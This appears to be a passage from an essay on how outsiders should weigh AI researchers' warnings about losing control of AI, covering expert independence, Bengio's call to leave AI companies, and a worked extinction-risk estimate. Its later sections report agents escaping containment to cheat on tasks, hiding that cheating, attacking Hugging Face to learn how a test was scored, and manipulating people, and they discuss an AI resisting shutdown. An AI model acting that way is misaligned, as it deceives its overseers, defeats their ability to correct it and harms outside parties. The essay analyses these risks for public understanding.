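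The number of experts who decline to warn also matters. If about 30 of every 100 experts would warn even when the danger was not serious, then only ten warnings from 100 experts would be strong evidence against serious danger. In reality, people refuse to sign letters for many reasons, so silence is weaker evidence than this example suggests.

Miller thinks Goldman overstates the importance of independence. Scientists who discuss a question together often reach a better conclusion than any of them would alone, and large groups can divide the work. This objection is fair when the group really is looking for mistakes, but not when people join because their friends have or because nobody in their circle would say the argument is weak.

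AI researchers' warnings probably fall between the extremes in the table. Many safety researchers have read the same books, attended the same fellowships and relied on the same few funders, and nearly half of the signatories of the July 2026 statement were from Anthropic. The same unreleased model may also have worried some of Anthropic's staff. If so, their agreement would be close to a single observation, although it could be a very informative one.

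But some people reached similar conclusions by different routes. Alan Turing expected machines to take control long before the AI safety movement existed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people who could not interfere with a machine once it started had to be sure they had given it the right purpose. Hinton became alarmed in 2023 largely because digital systems can copy what they learn to one another instantly, which brains cannot do. Bengio had heard the arguments for years and wanted to reject them, so his eventual agreement is stronger evidence than agreement from someone who found them attractive from the start.

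The warnings also meet Miller's diversity condition better than his imaginary tobacco studies do. They come from company employees, academics with no stake in the companies, and both Chinese and Western scientists. But the warnings do much worse on shared meaning. Miller describes a 1994 United Nations conference on population at which, according to one scholar, delegates agreed partly because terms such as "women's empowerment" were open to several interpretations. "Loss of control" is also open to several interpretations. One signatory might take it to mean agents that break into a website, and another might take it to mean the permanent end of human power.

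### Bengio's call for researchers to leave

On 8 October 2026 Bengio published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and to those "who trained on my work". He urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

If worried researchers resign, outsiders will find it harder to learn anything from the opinions of those who stay. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are very worried about losing control of AI. If 200 of the worried ones resign, the worried share of the staff will fall from 30% to 12.5% (100 of 800). A journalist who surveyed the staff before and after might report that fear had collapsed, although nobody had changed their mind or seen any new evidence. For the same reason, the places the 200 went to would seem to be growing more alarmed.

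Selection can also increase the share of worried people at a company. Anthropic has probably attracted such people by presenting itself as a company that takes the danger seriously. A reader can avoid these mistakes by tracking the same people's views over time, including those who leave, and asking what changed their minds.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about six weeks before Bengio's letter. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that he was joining METR and that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. At METR he can criticise any company without risking his job there, but he will see less of what happens inside them and will depend on being invited in. Similarly, if researchers follow Bengio's advice and leave, their knowledge of the latest models will soon be out of date, and less worried colleagues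 will write the company's risk reports.

Bengio may still be right that the researchers should leave the companies, if their presence mainly helps the companies look responsible. A mass resignation would also strongly signal their sincerity. But they could do it only once, and reassurances from the companies afterwards would deserve less trust. Bengio also has a stake in this, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and could employ some of those who leave.

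### What misbehaving AI systems can show

Outsiders should give more weight to evidence that doesn't depend on trusting experts, because experts' motives, numbers and choice of employer are uncertain guides. AI researchers have no agreed calculation for loss of control that critics could check step by step, as they checked the physicists' arguments. They also have no operating record comparable to the nuclear industry's 15,000 reactor-years. To turn OpenAI's 19 published cases of misbehaviour into an accident rate, outsiders would need to know how many tasks the agents performed and how many incidents nobody noticed.

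AI researchers can point to a growing number of observed failures. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, Bengio said that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Benton mentions Anthropic models that manipulated people on the internet. Some of this evidence doesn't depend on the word of people worried about extinction. Outside investigators read the agents' own records of the attack on Hugging Face, for example.

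These failures also give some AI researchers the beginnings of a track record. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, described how a system might score well without doing what its designers wanted. At the time few people outside the field could judge whether this would be a serious problem. Ten years later agents broke into another company's systems, largely to find out how a test was scored, and anyone could read about it.

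AI researchers' warnings have a mixed record. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Correctly predicting one kind of failure also doesn't show that someone can predict how bad such failures will become.

In a public debate in 2019, Yann LeCun argued that intelligent machines would have no reason to seek power, because the desire to dominate comes from human evolution rather than intelligence. Stuart Russell replied that a robot told to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people switching it off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was switched off. LeCun answered that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards.

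The attack on Hugging Face supports Russell's point, since the agents did something harmful in pursuit of an ordinary goal, with no sign that they wanted to dominate anyone. It also counts against LeCun's confidence in designers, because OpenAI's safeguards failed. But people discovered the attack and stopped it, and OpenAI could then try to correct the problem. The incident does not show whether people could do the same with a system much more capable than they are.

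To get from such incidents to extinction, several more things have to happen. Developers have to build AI far more capable than people. Its aims have to conflict with what people want, people have to fail to correct it in time, and the result has to be the death of everyone instead of some lesser disaster. Suppose a reader gives these steps chances of 50%, 30%, 30% and 20%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The incidents of 2026 then persuade this reader to raise the second figure to 60% and the third to 40%:

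Before: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.9%

After: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 2.4%

The estimate nearly triples, but it still depends heavily on the last step, which no incident has tested. A reader who put that step at 1% would arrive at 0.12%, and one who put it at 90% would arrive at about 11%. They would differ by a factor of 90 while agreeing about everything that the incidents can measure. Only arguments can narrow that gap at present, such as whether an AI system in control would have any reason to keep people alive, and laypeople may find some of those arguments easier to judge than the engineering. (Extinction could also come about in other ways, so these four steps are not the whole risk.)

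Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe AI researchers who say they cannot yet control their systems reliably, but much less reason to adopt any particular researcher's probability of extinction. Some decisions don't require such an estimate. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the scientists also want AI breaches made public, a request that makes sense if present control is imperfect. A ban on superintelligence is a much larger request, and the case for it depends more on the steps that nobody has observed. But even a 0.12% chance of extinction means nearly 10 million expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of effort to prevent extinction.
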